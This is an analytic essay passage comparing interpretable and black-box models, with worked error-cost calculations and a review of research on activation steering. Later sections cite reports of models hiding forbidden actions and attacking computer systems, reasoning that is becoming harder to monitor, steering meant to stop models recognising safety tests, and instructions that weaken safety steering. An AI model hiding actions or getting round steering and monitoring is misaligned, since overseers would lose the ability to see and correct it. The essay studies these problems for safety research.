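Much larger trials have exposed people to a steered model without letting them adjust the steering. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 70B to different degrees towards or away from seeking a relationship with the user, and assigned 3,534 people to the resulting versions. In a separate test with 297 people, the behaviour that participants noticed increased in proportion to steering strength,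 with no significant loss of coherence. The researchers preferred steering to prompts partly because participants' instructions were less likely to override it.

Of these people, 2,028 were assigned to talk to the model every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. They also reported more sadness when the conversations ended, and using the model brought no clear benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderate steering was more appealing than strong steering, so people who could set the strength themselves might choose a moderate level because they enjoyed it, without being any better off.

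## The argument over giving up accuracy for interpretability

In the experiments with sparrows and emails, people who saw a model's concepts did little better than people who saw only its answer. Because the gains were so small, it matters how much accuracy a model loses by using concepts. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that making a model interpretable often doesn't reduce its accuracy, so courts, lenders and hospitals should use interpretable models.

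### Many models, equally accurate

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, while the CORELS algorithm produced a model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives.

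A longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of a typing error, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. But she also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning predicted reoffending about equally well.

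Rudin's explanation is that when the data allow many different models to be about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably interpretable. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate it with loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven kinds of model were between 69.7 and 73.8 percent accurate, and the most accurate was interpretable. The models relied on different information. Scrambling one outside risk estimate raised a black-box model's loss by 18 percent but the interpretable model's by only 1 percent.

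*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) formalizes the argument, which can be pictured as a map. Each point on the map is a model, and models that make similar predictions are close together. Suppose every point lies within 1 kilometre of a simple model. If the region of accurate models has room for ten separate circles with a radius of 1 kilometre, it must contain at least ten simple models, one per circle, but a region only 100 metres across may contain none.

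Rudin and colleagues argue that noise makes this region large. Nothing in a prisoner's file, for example, determines whether the police will arrest them two years later. Complex models fit the random variation in such data and then do badly on new cases, so analysts switch to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those perform nearly as well as the best. The region can be tiny when a complicated rule determines every answer exactly. A finished black-box model is such a rule, so they expect a loss of accuracy when someone tries to imitate it with a simple model.

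### From tables to images and language

These examples all use tables, whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or debt. Even there, interpretable models can fall behind. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods for tabular data using Elo ratings, as in chess. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a readable contribution from each column and from some pairs of columns, reached 1292. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, reached 1532. On the usual chess scale, LightGBM would win on about 80 percent of datasets, but the ratings don't measure the size of each win.

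*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a black-box model with an AUC of 0.917 to an interpretable one with an AUC of 0.900. The interpretable model therefore ranked 10 percent of pairs wrongly, compared with 8.3 percent for the black-box model. The paper favours keeping the black-box model and explaining it afterwards, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations were nearly as accurate.

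Rudin objects that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that vision also has many equally accurate models. But this kind of interpretability is a weaker requirement than a strict concept bottleneck. The network shows which sparrow's head was similar, but not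 whether its colour or shape mattered.

Researchers have only begun to map the set of good models for images. According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), earlier methods handled only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data. The paper's method finds many good prototypical-part networks, but the paper does not show that the best of them matches the best black-box model in accuracy.

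The argument is weakest for language. Text is noisy because many next words are possible, but noise favours simple models mainly by making complex ones overfit. Overfitting is less of a danger with a trillion words of training text. There is also no obvious reason why every good language model should have a readable model close to it. Rudin and colleagues themselves treat images and text as cases where particular network designs clearly work best.

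In their report on Steerling, Madsen and colleagues argue that if many equally accurate language models work differently inside, even a perfect explanation describes only the one that a particular training run produced. They fix the concept list before training so that every run has to use the same concepts, though two runs could still use them differently. The company behind Steerling has evidence that this reduces accuracy only slightly, but that evidence doesn't include a comparison with a matching 8-billion-parameter model.

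Rudin suggests two laws for high-stakes decisions. One would ban a black-box model wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker law would require organisations that introduce black-box models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither would force anyone to accept lower accuracy, so they leave open what to do when the best interpretable model is less accurate than the black box.

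### London's case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should usually choose accuracy over interpretability. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on such drugs because the drugs have worked in practice. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting mistaken explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

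A less accurate diagnostic model misses more diseases or sends more healthy people for further tests. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for these errors. London would instead approve each system only for tasks on which it has proved reliable, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards.

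Hidden shortcuts are the most serious difficulty for this view. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images, which identifies the equipment and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. A shortcut like this raises accuracy on test images from the same hospitals, but accuracy can drop sharply when a hospital buys new machines. London's tests in varied settings would catch many such failures, but only for changes that somebody thought to include.

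London discusses a similar case, in which a neural network predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospitals sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The developers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the effect of asthma. London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is right, but a hospital about to make that mistake could notice it from a readable weight for asthma and not from a test of accuracy alone.

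Interpretability helps expose shortcuts only if the explanation is faithful. Rudin concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the "portable" shortcut. But a concept model can hide a shortcut, for example when its score for a bird's tail depends on the bird's head.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly. People often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following the advice would give better results, and they do so more when they cannot understand the algorithm. Doctors might therefore achieve more with a less accurate model they are willing to use. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always preferring the more accurate black-box model could itself be a "lethal prejudice", a charge others have made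 against preferring interpretable models.

London also wants trials that measure patients' health, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do before anyone has run those trials. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations of a black-box model can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate.

### How many errors people would have to correct

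Suppose a black-box model is right 90 percent of the time and a concept model 87 percent. These figures, and all the others in this calculation, are illustrative. In 1,000 cases, the black-box model makes 100 errors and the concept model 130. If people correct a share c of the concept model's errors and spoil a share s of its 870 right answers, the concept model comes out ahead when

130 × c − 870 × s > 30

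People who never spoil a right answer have to correct just over 23 percent of the errors. If they spoil 2 percent of the right answers, they lose 17 of them and have to correct 36 percent of the errors. If they spoil 5 percent, they have to correct 57 percent. If they spoil more than 11.5 percent, even correcting every error is not enough.

In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrections fixed 61 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 10 percent of right ones, which helped a weaker model. The same rates would lower the accuracy of an 87 percent model to about 86 percent, because it has nearly seven times as many right answers as wrong ones.

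People can also use their own knowledge to review a black-box model's answers. If they fix 10 more answers than they make wrong, the model's accuracy rises to 91 percent. The concept model then needs 40 net corrections to match that, equal to 31 percent of its errors.

If checking is free and every error costs the same amount, that amount doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. It matters once checkers have to be paid. Suppose checking the concept model costs $2 per case and nobody checks the black-box model.

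| Cost of one error | Net corrections needed per 1,000 cases | Share of the concept model's errors (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 130 | 100 |
| $50 | 70 | 54 |
| $100 | 50 | 38 |
| $1,000 | 32 | 25 |

Checking cannot be worthwhile for minor errors, such as a poor film recommendation. As errors become more serious, the requirement drops toward 23 percent but never falls below it.

Errors in the same task can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed disease as 10. If the black-box model misses 40 diseases and raises 60 false alarms, its total is 460. If the concept model misses 50 and raises 80, its total is 580. Catching 13 of the diseases the concept model missed, a tenth of all its errors, would lower its total to 450 and put it ahead, while removing all 80 false alarms would lower it only to 500.

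### Auditing and correcting advanced models

The calculation assumes that errors are common enough to count. With advanced language models, people worry more about rare and serious failures, which hardly affect a benchmark score. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage once in 100,000 uses, or $100 per use on average. If an ordinary error costs $100, losing 3 points of accuracy costs $3 per use, so an interpretable model would be worth using if it prevented more than 3 percent of the serious failures. If those failures happened only once in 10 million uses, they would cost $1 per use, and preventing all of them would not make up for the lost accuracy. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often serious failures happen, which nobody can measure well in advance.

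Recent events have strengthened the case for looking inside models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers increasingly need interpretability to investigate unwanted behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

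Reasons to want interpretability are not necessarily reasons to give up accuracy for it, because researchers can read a finished model's activations without making it less accurate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving practical safety problems. A built-in concept layer justifies a loss of accuracy only if it does something that tools for finished models cannot.

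Adebayo (2024), the chief executive of Guide Labs, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* for building concepts into models. Adebayo argues that ordinary training does not constrain how a model organises its knowledge, so tools applied afterwards may find patterns that mean little, and cites experiments in which sparse autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on several tests of interpretability. A model with built-in concepts could also be easier to correct. Adebayo reports that suppressing the responsible concepts in Steerling cut harmful outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples.

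That is a useful correction to make without retraining, but it leaves nearly three in ten outputs harmful. Adebayo gives no figure for its effect on harmless answers. If Steerling's concepts reduce accuracy, a buyer would also need to know whether a steering vector could make the same correction in an ordinary model.

### Whether steering will keep working

Correcting models by steering may become harder as they improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that steering must be strong enough that the model does not recover from it, but not so strong that the model becomes incoherent. As models get better at detecting and repairing their own mistakes, there may be no strength that meets both conditions. One use at risk is steering a model so that it does not recognise a safety test as a test.

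The post describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes call a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still solve simple coding problems, but the largest became incoherent before it gave the wrong answer. Two further questions, tried on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

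This is weak evidence for a general limit. A contrastive vector is usually an average over hundreds of pairs, and the coding test had only five questions. The author also suspects that a specific false fact is unusually hard to instil, perhaps because larger models store facts more redundantly.

In a much larger test, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them with sparse autoencoder features for unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of 4,877 replies, while each of the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, no model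 restarted in 7,892 trials.

The judge counted only recoveries that the model announced, so it may have missed others. Even so, a recovery rate of 3.8 percent is far too low to make steering useless. Only one large model showed the effect, so McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether it comes from size, design or training. Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did.

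The effect of instructions is more worrying for anyone who relies on steering for safety. Telling Llama to get back on track whenever it drifted off topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8 percent. A user might weaken a steering vector meant to keep the model safe with a similar instruction, although McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant topics. The same resistance could also protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, because the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful.

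Other results conflict with these. The effect of Kirk and colleagues' vector grew in proportion to its strength in a Llama model of the same size, and larger models tolerated stronger steering in Braun and colleagues' experiments. Steering a model's manner may be easier than making it assert something false or ignore the question.

Better methods might also make steering work on larger models. One reader of the forum post reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters with a method that works through the model's weights. The author welcomed such improvements but pointed out that safety would then depend on researchers finding a new steering method each time models outgrew the old one.
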